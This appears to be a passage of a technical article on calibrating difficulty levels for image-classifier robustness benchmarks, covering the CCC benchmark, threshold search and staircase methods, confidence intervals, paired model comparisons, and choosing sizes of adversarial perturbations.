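CCC has three difficulty levels. Press and colleagues report accuracies of 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard, which correspond to target error rates of 66%, 83% and 98%. At each level, they made nine runs of 7.5 million images, using three orders of corruptions and three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per point on the path).

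### Why the code says 40, 20 and 0

The instructions for the *RDumb* code set the baseline to 40 for CCC-Easy, 20 for CCC-Medium and 0 for CCC-Hard, rather than 34, 17 and 2%. The baseline is the accuracy that the path search aims for, whereas 34, 17 and 2% are close to what the ResNet-50 scored on the finished runs (34.1, 17.3 and 1.5%). On CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, the score is about six-sevenths of the target. Press and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, but the finished runs crop and flip every image at random, which may have made the images harder to classify than those used for calibration.

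A baseline of 0 cannot be reached, because even random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%, so the search looks for the lowest accuracy available. The path lengths fit this reading. Paths have 11 to 36 points in CCC-Easy and 21 to 41 in CCC-Medium, but every path in CCC-Hard has exactly 41. A path of that length is the longest possible, running from the first corruption alone at strength 5 to the second alone at strength 5. If accuracy falls whenever either strength rises, the hardest such path passes through the point where both corruptions are at full strength. CCC-Hard is then better described as the most severe setting on the scale than as a set with a target of 2%.

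The target also affects which corruptions can be used. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) lists the corruption types at each CCC level. One list has every type except brightness, a second also lacks JPEG compression, and a third has only Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and contrast. The paper assigns the shortest list to CCC-Easy and the longest to CCC-Hard, but these two labels are probably swapped. The ResNet-50's accuracy at level 5 averages 3.1% on the four types in the shortest list and 18.0% on all 15 types, and only the first figure is near the 1.3% that Lim and colleagues measured on CCC-Hard. With the labels exchanged, the lists make sense, because brightness is too mild to bring the reference model's accuracy down to 40%, and JPEG compression is too mild to bring it down to 20%. However, the pseudocode by Press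 and colleagues draws from all 15 types at every level.

If the corrected lists are right, a model's drop in accuracy from CCC-Medium to CCC-Hard combines the effects of harder images and a shift to mostly noise distortions. A builder with several target error rates can avoid this by using the same distortions at every level, limited to those that can reach all the targets.

### What the constant difficulty revealed

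Press and colleagues made CCC to study test-time adaptation, which keeps adjusting a model's weights during use by learning from the incoming unlabeled images. Tent, an early method, adjusts the weights to make the model more confident in its answers. Press and colleagues say a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation.

Earlier researchers had tested such methods on all the level 5 images of ImageNet-C, one corruption type after another. The types differ so much in difficulty that accuracy jumps at every change, and an observer can hardly tell a failing method from a series of hard corruptions. On CCC the unadapted ResNet-50 stays near one accuracy, so a lasting decline points to the adaptation. These are average accuracies for the ResNet-50, in per cent:

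| Method | Level 5 sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA and ETA seemed to work well on the older sequence but collapsed on CCC. The most successful method in the table just restores the original weights at regular intervals, and Press and colleagues introduced it as a deliberately simple baseline. EATA was the only other method in the table to stay above the unadapted ResNet-50 at every level, but it collapsed when they applied it to a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% on CCC-Medium compared with 42.0% for the transformer without adaptation.

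These findings cannot be attributed to constant difficulty alone, because CCC runs are also ten times as long as the older sequence and change gradually. The unadapted model scores almost the same on the older sequence (18.0%) and on CCC-Medium (17.3%), so average difficulty does not explain the findings. Length alone may not explain them either, since Tent had not collapsed after 100 million images on an endless sequence of level 5 corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures. Constant difficulty provided a flat baseline, which made a slow decline visible.

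Later work has partly superseded these results. When Lim and colleagues repeated the test, ETA's accuracy on CCC-Medium averaged 19.0% instead of 1.1%, and its nine runs ranged from 3.4% to 28.4%. ROID, a method from 2024, was more accurate than the unadapted ResNet-50 at all three difficulty levels. So was Lim and colleagues' own method, which reached 22.2% on CCC-Hard. It resets only part of the network, and only when the predictions become concentrated on a few classes. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects to regular resets because accuracy drops after each one, and notes that Press and colleagues tested only common corruptions.

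A test set can hold difficulty constant and still favour one method through another part of its design, such as how long each corruption lasts, so a result from one schedule may not hold under another. In a further experiment, Lim and colleagues let each corruption last for a random time instead of a fixed one. On one CCC-Hard run with fixed times, adding regular resets to ROID raised its accuracy from 9.6 to 14.0%. With random times, the resets lowered it slightly, from 16.5 to 16.0%.

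### Equal error for one model, unequal difficulty for another

*CCC*, presented at a workshop in 2022, describes the first version of the CCC benchmark as "well-calibrated" in its abstract. The calibration used a ResNet-50, but two corruptions that cause equally many errors in a ResNet-50 may differ greatly in difficulty for a model that processes images in another way.

Press and colleagues answer that unadapted vision transformers also have a stable accuracy on CCC. Lim and colleagues' results support this for whole runs. Across the nine runs of CCC-Medium, the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the ResNet-50. But a run at the middle speed averages over about 110 transitions, so its accuracy can be steady even if accuracy on single transitions is not. If the transitions were independent, 0.6 points between runs would correspond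 to about 6 points between transitions for the transformer, and 0.2 to about 2 for the ResNet-50. Part of this difference is expected, because the same change in difficulty changes an accuracy near 50% more than one near 17%. The claim of equal difficulty therefore holds for the transformer over a long run, but probably not for every pair of corruptions.

Comparing the three levels gives a clearer test. The accuracies come from Lim and colleagues. The log-odds of an accuracy p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). If two models follow logistic curves of equal steepness, the gap between their log-odds should be the same at every level. The last column is the gap in accuracy divided by its standard error for 1,000 separate images per model.

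| Level | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC-Easy | 33.9% | 54.9% | 21.0 | 0.87 | 9.7 |
| CCC-Medium | 16.9% | 41.7% | 24.9 | 1.26 | 12.7 |
| CCC-Hard | 1.3% | 14.8% | 13.6 | 2.61 | 11.5 |

The gap in log-odds triples. From CCC-Medium to CCC-Hard, the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of about 16 for the ResNet-50 and only about 4 for the transformer. The levels have the same order for both models, but the distance between them depends on the model. The table also shows a limit of the 50% rule. Both models are closest to 50% on CCC-Easy, yet the two harder levels separate them better. These two models are too different for the rule, which applies to similar models whose accuracy falls at a similar rate.

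The transformer's figure on CCC-Hard is uncertain. Press and colleagues report 22.0% for a ViT-B/16, although the two studies agree to within 0.3 points on CCC-Medium. Different trained versions of the same architecture could explain the discrepancy, but neither study confirms this.

Results on smaller images are stronger evidence that a distortion's difficulty is not universal. Lim and colleagues grouped the corruption types in two CIFAR datasets into easy, medium and hard by the starting model's accuracy. Impulse noise was hard in the ten-class dataset but easy in the 100-class dataset. Both the model and the classes changed, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but anyone who applied the first grouping to the second dataset would have been badly wrong about impulse noise. A useful check is to run at least one model that differs from the reference at the chosen strengths and publish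 both models' accuracy for each distortion.

### Looser uses of a reference model

*RDumb++* (2026) still uses CCC-Medium, with its baseline of 20, to test new resetting methods, though with runs of one million images instead of 7.5 million. Some recent tests use a reference model without adjusting distortion strength to it. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) keeps the strength fixed and orders corruptions by the starting model's error at level 5, either from hardest to easiest or the reverse.

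Lim and colleagues also use the starting model's accuracy to choose distortions. For one test they kept the four ImageNet-C types on which the model scored below 10% at level 5, and for another they kept four styles of picture, such as sketches and paintings, on which it scored below 50%. They describe the difficulty within each group as consistent, but an upper limit doesn't ensure this, since styles with accuracies of 10% and 49% would both qualify for the second test. Matching every distortion to the same accuracy takes more work and requires a strength that the builder can adjust, which a sketch doesn't have.

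### Which model, and how many

The builder should publish the reference model's exact weights, or at least a checksum for them, along with the resizing and cropping applied to images beforehand. The architecture's name is not enough to identify the model, because training can matter as much as architecture. On CCC-Medium, Press and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 scored 17.3%. The same network scored 27.9% after training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training picture. Adding a second augmentation method, DeepAugment, raised the score to 38.9%, above the 33.2% of a small Swin transformer.

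An old reference model has been tested by many people and anyone can run it, but its errors may be a poor guide to those of current models. Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that robustness relative to clean accuracy had hardly changed from AlexNet to the ResNets, so for a while an old baseline was a reasonable guide. By 2023, Press and colleagues considered AlexNet out of date and chose ResNet-50, which later models have since outperformed. A current reference model represents current models better, but it needs stronger distortions to reach the same error rate, and these bring the pictures closer to the point where people can no longer recognise them.

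A builder can still use an old reference model by adjusting the target error rate. For example, the builder might want models about as good as ViT-B/16 to score near 50%. In Lim and colleagues' results, ViT-B/16 scores 54.9% where the ResNet-50 scores 33.9%, and 41.7% where the ResNet-50 scores 16.9%. Interpolating between these points gives a target accuracy of about 28% for the ResNet-50, or an error rate of about 72%. The builder should then test ViT-B/16 at the resulting distortion strengths, because the interpolation may not hold for every distortion.

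Several reference models make the levels depend less on the peculiarities of one. With M models, the simplest rule applies the target to their average error:

$$s^{*} = \min\Big\{\,s : \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m(s) \ge \tau\,\Big\}$$

Averaging the error rates of several reference models can hide differences between them. If two models both have an error of 50% in fog, but errors of 20% and 80% under a mosaic, the average is 50% for both distortions even though only the fog is equally hard for both models. The builder can require every reference model's error to fall within a band, say 40 to 60%, and mark the distortions for which no strength achieves this. The models should differ in architecture and training, since five versions of one network may share most of their errors. Selecting images that a reference model misclassifies puts that model at a disadvantage, and using several models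 spreads this disadvantage among them. The amount of computation rises with the number of models, and a second reference for CCC would have required another 463 million classifications.

Replacing the reference model changes what the levels mean. If someone rebuilt CCC-Medium so that ViT-B/16 scored 17%, the new level would be about as hard as the current CCC-Hard, where that model scores 14.8%. A model that scored 42% on the old level might score 17% on the new one, even though the model itself had not changed. The safest course is to keep the old images and their distortion strengths available, include the new reference in the names of the new levels, and test a few different kinds of models on both versions to show how far the scale has moved. A single correction still would not reliably convert old scores into new ones, because the accuracy of the ResNet-50 and the transformer falls at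 different rates as the levels get harder.

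## Finding the stopping level from a limited number of images

After choosing a reference model and a target error rate, the builder must find the distortion strength at which the model reaches the target. The model's true error rate at a given strength is its error over all the pictures that the calibration images represent. The builder can't measure this directly, because they have only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled calibration images, and the measured error depends partly on which images are in the set.

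### Three search procedures

The simplest search starts with the weakest distortion and steps upward until the measured error reaches the target:

```
for k = 1 to K:                  # levels in order of strength
    e = measured_error(k)        # share of calibration images misclassified
    if e >= target: return k, e
return "target not reached"
```

Bisection halves the range at each step. The builder first checks that the error at the top level reaches the target.

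```
low = 0; high = K                # level 0 is the clean image
while high - low > 1:
    mid = floor((low + high) / 2)
    if measured_error(mid) >= target: high = mid
    else: low = mid
return high
```

With 20 levels, bisection needs at most five measurements after that check, while stepping upward may need 20. Bisection relies on the error rising with strength, because after each measurement it discards part of the range without testing it.

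Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study the same search when every measurement is noisy. Given a row of coins sorted by their chance of landing heads, they look for where that chance crosses a target. For the builder, each coin is a distortion strength, a flip is a test on one random calibration image, and heads is a wrong answer. Neighbouring coins can be too alike to tell apart, so Gretta and Price accept any answer within a margin ε of the target. Their baseline method is bisection with many flips at each step. For 20 levels, a target of 50% and a margin of 3 percentage points, about 1,500 images per step keep the risk of choosing the wrong half at about 1% per step, or 5% over the whole search. They also give a Bayesian search designed to need fewer flips, but report an advantage over the baseline only from about 1,000 coins, far more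 levels than a builder needs.

The third procedure measures several levels and fits a curve to all of them:

```
for each chosen level k:
    wrong[k] = number of errors among n[k] calibration images
fit a smooth curve e(s) to the counts
return the strength s at which e(s) = target
```

Wichmann and Hill (2001) describe such a fit for psychophysics, the study of how people's responses depend on the physical strength of a stimulus. The chance of a correct answer at stimulus strength x is

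$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x;\alpha,\beta)$$

where F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, α and β set its position and steepness, γ is the accuracy from guessing, and λ is the lapse rate, the share of errors that people make however clear the stimulus is. The fit chooses the values under which the observed counts are most probable. For a classifier, F falls as the distortion gets stronger, γ is roughly the chance level, and λ is the error on clean images.

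Setting λ to zero can distort the fit. In Wichmann and Hill's example of six blocks of 50 trials, a single wrong answer at the easiest level then cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If λ can vary, the slope barely changes, to 1.062. They limit λ to 6%, arguing that a person who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacement. A classifier's clean error is often much higher than 6%, as AlexNet's was, so the builder should measure it and drop the limit on λ.

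The invented ten-class model from the start has errors of 20% on clean images and 26, 36, 51, 69 and 86% at levels 1 to 5. Suppose the builder measures only levels 1 and 5 and fits a logistic curve through them. The curve reaches an error of 50% at strength 2.61 with λ at 20%, and at 2.13 with λ at zero. Interpolating in the full list of errors gives errors of about 45% and 38% at those strengths. Even the better curve misses the 50% target because neither measurement was near it. A straight line between levels 2 and 3 reaches 50% at strength 2.93, without any theory about the curve's shape.

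In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) applied psychophysical curves to image classifiers. They smoothed the measured accuracies with a 15-point moving average instead of fitting a function. From each class, their procedure uses only the picture for which the model gives the correct class its highest score. The model therefore starts at its best, but a builder who calibrated on such pictures would probably set the strength too high for ordinary ones.

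### Staircases from psychophysics

An adaptive procedure uses the answers so far to choose the next strength. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, describes the simplest, the up-down method or staircase, for hearing tests: make the sound quieter after a positive response and louder after a negative one. For a classifier, the same idea looks like this:

```
s = starting strength
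repeat until the direction has changed 8 times:
    distort a new calibration image at strength s
    if the reference model is right: s = s + step
    else: s = s - step
return the average of the strengths at the turning points
```

The strength hovers around the level that gives a 50% error rate. Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight reversals. To reach other error rates, the procedure requires a run of answers before it changes the strength. If it raises the strength only after two correct answers in a row, the strength settles where p² = 0.5, so the accuracy p is 70.7% and the error rate is 29.3%.

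| Raise the strength after | Lower it after | Error rate where it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct answer | 1 wrong answer | 50% |
| 2 correct in a row | 1 wrong answer | 29.3% |
| 3 correct in a row | 1 wrong answer | 20.6% |
| 1 correct answer | 2 wrong in a row | 70.7% |
| 1 correct answer | 4 wrong in a row | 84.1% |

Making the upward and downward steps different sizes allows any error rate to be targeted. If p is the probability of a correct classification, the distortion strength settles where p times the upward step equals (1−p) times the downward step. For a target error of 41.5%, the upward step should be 0.71 times the downward one. The first steps should err on the large side because, according to Levitt, an initial step of twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25%, while one of half the best size eliminates nearly all of it.

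Later methods use the whole record of answers. The maximum-likelihood methods that King-Smith et al. (1994) review run each trial at the strength currently most likely to be the threshold, which is the strength that produces the target performance. QUEST, a popular method of this kind, starts with a prior probability for each possible threshold and updates these probabilities after every answer. According to the documentation of Psychtoolbox, a software library for vision experiments, the original 1983 QUEST paper recommended the most probable threshold as the final estimate, while King-Smith et al. recommended the mean of the distribution.

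Adaptive methods reduce the number of trials needed in experiments with people. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated tests of 60 to 120 trials. When performance rose steadily with stimulus strength, the Bayesian adaptive methods had a median bias below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for a fixed list of levels. With 120 trials, the two best methods were 3.6 times as precise as the fixed list.

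Much less of this saving carries over to a classifier. People tire and remember, so trials are scarce. A model with fixed weights does neither, and testing 5,000 photographs at 20 levels takes only 100,000 classifications. The scarce resource is labelled photographs, and a staircase uses each of them at a single strength. Adaptive methods are still worthwhile where each answer is expensive, as with human viewers or a very slow model. (A model that adapts during the test is a special case, because its error at a fixed strength can drift.)

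Levitt's distinction between placing observations and estimating from them does apply here. He writes, "No amount of statistical manipulation can overcome the effects of bad placing of observations." The curve through levels 1 and 5 had this problem. A builder can first test all the levels with a few hundred images, then use the remaining images at the levels near the target.

### How far a measured error rate can be off

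An error rate ê measured on n independent images has a standard error of √(ê(1−ê)/n), and the formula gives the same result for accuracy. Press and colleagues calibrated CCC on 5,000 images. With that many images, an accuracy of 17% has a standard error of √(0.17 × 0.83 / 5,000) = 0.0053, or about 0.5 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 16% to 18%.

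Solving it for n gives the number of images needed for an interval of ±h:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,e\,(1-e)}{h^2}$$

| 95% interval | Images needed at 50% error | Images needed at 83% error |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 217 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 603 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,356 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 5,421 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many images. The builder can estimate the uncertainty in the stopping level by dividing the uncertainty in the error rate by the slope of the error curve. In the invented example, the error rate rises by 15 points from level 2 to level 3. With 1,000 images and a 50% error rate, the standard error is 1.6 points, which corresponds to about a tenth of a level. Where the curve is flatter, the same number of images locates the stopping level less precisely.

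The simple interval fails near 0% and 100%. If a model misclassifies 198 of 200 images, the simple interval for its error rate runs from 97.6% to 100.4%, but an error rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, runs from 96.4% to 99.7%.

### Stopping at the first crossing

Stepping upward is biased toward stopping too early, and larger samples reduce this bias but do not remove it. Suppose the target error rate is 50%, the true error rates at three successive levels are 46%, 49% and 52%, and the builder tests 200 fresh images at each level. The builder should stop at the third level. At the first level, the expected number of errors is 92, with a standard deviation of 7.05, and the builder stops if there are 100 or more. The binomial probability of this is 14.4%.

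In those cases, the observed error averages 51.6%, although the true error is 46%. The builder stops only when the sample has at least 100 errors, so every sample that leads to a stop at this level overstates the error. If the search continues past the first level, the builder may still stop too early at the second. Overall, the builder stops before the third level half the time.

| Level | True error | Fresh images: chance of stopping here | Fresh images: average error observed | Same images: chance of stopping here | Same images: average error observed |
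|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 14% | 51.6% | 14% | 51.6% |
| 2 | 49% | 36% | 52.3% | 27% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 52% | 37% | 53.6% | 32% | 51.5% |
| Later | above 52% | 13% | | 26% | |

The last two columns give the results when the builder uses the same 200 photographs at every level, assuming that a photograph misclassified at one level stays misclassified at all stronger ones. The chance of stopping at the first level is unchanged, but the chance of stopping before the third falls from 50 to 42%, because the builder no longer draws new photographs for the second level. The difference grows with the number of levels. With five closely spaced levels, all with true errors of about 46%, the chance of stopping at one of them is 54% with new photographs but remains about 14% with the same ones. If some misclassified photographs are classified correctly at higher strengths, the chance lies between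 the values for new and reused photographs.

If the builder reuses the same photographs throughout, an unusually hard batch raises the measured error at every level, so the whole curve shifts but still looks smooth. The batch is probably hard for other models too, so if the builder also reports their results on it, those accuracies will be too low.

Psychologists met this bias long ago in the method of limits. The experimenter weakens a stimulus step by step until the first negative response, then takes the average of the last two levels as the threshold. Levitt warns that the result can be substantially biased, by an amount that depends on the step size and the starting level. The staircase avoids stopping at the first change by going on through several reversals. (A single photograph that gets a new noise pattern at every level also has repeated chances to fail.)

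### Choosing on some images and reporting on others

The most important remedy is to divide the photographs before the search. The builder chooses the level using the calibration images, then measures the error at that level once on images not used to choose it. In the example, a builder who stopped at the first level with an observed error of 51.6% might test 2,000 unused images. The new estimate would be 46%, give or take 2.2 points, regardless of the search results.

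The builder can then publish the set with both the 50% target and the 46% achieved error, or resume the search with more calibration images. After resuming, the builder would have to measure the final error on another group of unused images. Trying different levels on the reporting images until one gives 50% would turn them into calibration images and bring the bias back.

A stricter stopping rule also helps. Instead of the measured error, the builder can require its lower confidence bound to reach the target τ:

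$$\hat e - 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat e\,(1-\hat e)}{n}} \;\ge\; \tau$$

With 200 images and a target of 50%, the builder needs 112 errors, or 56%, to stop. In the example with fresh images, this lowers the chance of stopping before the third level from 50% to 3%. However, a builder who reaches the third level stops there only 14% of the time, and usually goes on to stronger distortions than necessary. This problem is much smaller with 2,000 images, where a measured error of about 51.8% is enough. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk in each test, so if many levels are just below the target, the builder should divide that risk by the number of those levels.

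This rule suits a set that must be at least as difficult as the target. To get as close to the target as possible, it is better to measure the error at every level on the same large group of calibration images, choose the level with the error closest to the target, and report that level's error on images not used for calibration.

### Levels that jump over the target and curves that cross it twice

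If the levels are coarse, the builder can miss the target error even with perfect measurement. In the invented example, the error rises from 51% at level 3 to 69% at level 4, so a builder aiming for 60% ends at 69%. The large transformer's curve on LAION-C's checkerboard distortion has an even bigger jump. If the setting is continuous, the builder can interpolate, to about strength 3.5 in the invented example, and measure the error there. If the setting allows only whole steps, such as the number of times frosted-glass blur shuffles the pixels, the builder has to accept the miss and publish the achieved error. Mixing equal numbers of images from levels 3 and 4 would give an average error of 60%, but only for this model, and the set would no longer have a single strength.

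A curve that rises and falls causes more trouble because the search procedures can disagree. Suppose the true errors at six levels are 30, 54, 47, 58, 70 and 80%, and the target is 50%. Stepping upward stops at level 2. Bisection measures 47% at level 3, moves up and returns level 4 without measuring level 2. A staircase can settle near either of the two places where the error rises through 50%. Where the error falls through 50%, a correct answer leads to a stronger distortion, which makes the next answer more likely to be correct, so the staircase moves away from that crossing.

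Chopin and colleagues simulated people whose performance peaks and then declines as the stimulus grows. Methods that assumed a steady rise had median biases above 4,000%, while versions that allowed for a decline kept the median bias below 5%. The 4,000% figure comes from a simulated test of depth perception, but the same problem affects any search that assumes a steady rise. A more flexible curve can produce false thresholds, however. When Chopin and colleagues fitted one to responses at fixed levels, they got a measurable threshold for 56 to 63% of simulated participants who had answered at random.

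The builder should therefore measure all the levels and look at the points before trusting a fitted crossing. The dip from 54 to 47% in the example is only 1.4 standard errors with 200 fresh images per level, so it could be chance. With 2,000 per level, it would be 4.4. If the dip is real, the builder can keep the lowest level that reaches the target, or choose the lowest level from which the error stays there:

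$$s' = \min\{\,s : e(t) \ge \tau \ \text{ for every tested } t \ge s\,\}$$

This gives level 4 instead of level 2. Both rules are defensible, but the builder has to choose one before seeing the errors.

### Comparing two models on the same distorted images

When two models classify the same images, many images are easy for both or hard for both and reveal nothing about which model is better. A paired test uses the images on which exactly one of them is right. Suppose that models A and B classify 1,000 distorted photographs:

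| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 450 | 50 |
| **A wrong** | 80 | 420 |

A scores 50% and B scores 53%. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 130 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B. A split of 80 to 50 or worse would then occur about once in 90 times. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. With b images that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

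$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

which is 1.1 points here, so the difference of 3 points is 2.6 standard errors. Treating the results as two separate samples would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and the difference would look like chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), written for tests of language models, recommends the paired calculation wherever practicable and asks developers to publish the differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. In the example the correlation is 0.74. The lower it is, the less pairing helps.

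Pairing also reduces the number of images needed. If the models disagree on 13% of images, the builder needs about 1,130 photographs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. With separate samples, the builder would need about 4,350 per model. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations and includes a simulation for models that tend to make errors on the same items.

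Comparing many models requires a further correction. The 58 models in LAION-C form 1,653 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 83 of those pairs would still test as different at the 5% level. *evalci* compares every pair and can apply Holm's procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of pairs, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit.

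### Why copies of one photograph are not independent

The formulas so far assume that every image is a separate draw. If a builder distorts 1,000 photographs in 15 ways, the set has 15,000 images but still only 1,000 photographs. A dog half hidden behind a fence is likely to be difficult in fog, in noise and under blur. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's successes on two copies of the same photograph, and m the number of copies. The set is then worth

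$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Gm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images, where G is the number of photographs. If ρ is 0.4, the 15,000 images are worth about 2,270. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.05 points and not the 0.41 that the ordinary formula gives. More copies hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be worth only G/ρ, or 2,500 images.

Each CCC run draws 7.5 million distorted, cropped images from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, so each photograph appears about 150 times on average. Press and colleagues describe their procedure as able to generate very long datasets without reusing images, which is true of the distorted crops but not of the photographs. The length of a run helps to show whether an adapting model declines over time, but does little to show how the model would perform on other photographs.

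The builder doesn't need to estimate ρ. If every photograph has the same number of copies, it is enough to average the results within each photograph and treat the averages as the data:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the } G \text{ averages}}{\sqrt{G}}$$

To compare two models, the builder first averages the difference between their results within each photograph. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the general method, clustered standard errors, for test questions that come in related groups. Frames from one video or several pictures of the same object also form such groups.

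All copies of a photograph must also stay together when the builder divides the data between calibration and reporting. If a foggy copy helped set the stopping level, a noisy copy of the same photograph is not independent data for reporting. To estimate the uncertainty of the stopping level, the builder can draw G photographs at random from the calibration group, with repeats allowed, keep all the levels of each photograph together, and run the search again. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of searches that end at each level shows how much the choice depended on the particular photographs.

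## Raising the strength of adversarial perturbations

The strength of an adversarial perturbation is a limit on its size. Within that limit, a search program looks for the change that most reduces one particular model's accuracy, whereas the details of a corruption are chosen at random once its strength is set. The measured accuracy therefore depends on the search as well as the model, and a poor search can make a weak model look robust.

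Optimising the distortion can also reverse a comparison between models. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built adversarial versions of fog, snow and other distortions. In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested eight such distortions with and without optimisation. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy on random distortions and 1.6% on optimised ones. A ResNet-50 trained to resist attack did worse on the random distortions, at 43.2%, but better on the optimised ones, at 13.9%. Optimised images need not look more distorted. In Kang and colleagues' snow attack, the snowflakes became fainter during optimisation, yet the images caused more errors than heavy random snowfall did.

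### The size limit and the search

The L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value. The L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others change little. For fog, the search adjusts the numbers a program uses to draw the cloud pattern. The limit applies to those numbers, so a fog limit of 128 is not comparable to a pixel change of 128.

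The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

```
delta = random change within the limit
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of the loss with respect to delta
    delta = delta + a step in the direction that raises the loss
    delta = nearest change that is within the limit
return the image with delta applied
```

The loss rises as the model becomes less confident in the correct class, and the gradient shows how each part of the perturbation affects the loss. If the L∞ limit is 4 and a step takes the change to one pixel from 3 to 5, the last line of the loop brings it back to 4. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, but it makes the search far more effective. When Kaufmann and colleagues tried 1,000 perturbations per image by randomised grid search, accuracy stayed at 74.1%. The gradient search lowered it to 7.2%.

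Kang and colleagues use a targeted attack, picking a wrong class at random for each image and pushing the model towards it for 200 steps. An untargeted attack would probably give lower accuracies, because any wrong answer counts as a success.

### Accuracy at a fixed limit and the smallest perturbation

A tester can fix the limit and report accuracy, or look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image and report the median size. Suppose the smallest perturbations for five photographs have these sizes:

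| | Smallest perturbations | Median | Accuracy at limit 2 | Accuracy at limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 3, 3, 6, 12 | 3 | 80% | 40% |
| Model B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 100% | 0% |

A and B have the same median, but B is better at a limit of 2 and A is better at a limit of 4. The full accuracy curve includes all these figures.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting this curve and suggests bisecting the limit for each image to save computation. Bisection is safer here than for corruptions because every perturbation allowed at a limit of 4 is also allowed at 8, so true worst-case accuracy can't rise with the limit. A real search may still succeed at 4 and fail at 8, so the tester should keep every successful perturbation and count it at all larger limits.

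Recent work favours the curve over a single number. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the main tool that should drive robustness evaluations, and computes it with minimum-norm attacks, which search directly for the smallest successful perturbation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds published attacks hard to compare because some papers report the success rate at a fixed limit and others the median perturbation size, and because they use different models, different amounts of computation and sometimes faulty implementations. Some work still uses fixed limits, for example *VanillaBench*.

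The measured median size also depends on how well the attack searches for small perturbations. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) introduced an attack that found errors at a median L2 distance of 1.15 on a defended model for handwritten digits, compared with 3.24 for an established attack. For its L∞ tests, the paper chose a separate limit for each model so that the best attack left about 50% accuracy. This applies the target error rule from the earlier sections to a comparison of attacks. Because each model has its own limit, the resulting accuracies can't be used to rank the models.

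### How Kang and colleagues chose their sizes

Kang and colleagues wanted to test a defence against perturbations that its developers had not anticipated, over a range of sizes wide enough to avoid misleading results. They worked with ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Their reference models were ResNet-50 networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means that the training program attacks the network at every step and trains it on the attacked images. For each type of perturbation they proceeded as follows:

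1. They set the lower end of the range at the largest size that did little harm. There, an adversarially trained network still scored within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network scored on clean images.
2. They doubled the size repeatedly.
3. They set the upper end at the smallest size that either pushed an adversarially trained network below 25% accuracy or produced images that confused people.
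4. At each size in the range, they recorded the best accuracy that any network trained against this type of perturbation achieved. They call it the Adversarial Training Accuracy, or ATA.
5. They chose the six sizes whose ATA values came closest, in total absolute difference, to the six values for the L∞ attack.

For CIFAR-10 they stopped at 40% instead of 25%, because with only ten classes chance level is higher.

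The matching in step 5 gives different perturbation types similar difficulty at each level. Gabor noise, a pattern of overlaid stripes, had ten sizes from 6.25 to 3,200 and therefore 210 possible sets of six. Kang and colleagues' code page lists the chosen sizes and ATA values, three rows of which are shown here with the size in brackets:

| Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
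|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.6% (1) | 82.1% (2) | 76.2% (4) | 66.9% (8) | 40.1% (16) | 12.9% (32) |
| Gabor noise | 84.0% (6.25) | 79.8% (12.5) | 79.8% (25) | 66.2% (400) | 44.7% (800) | 14.6% (1,600) |
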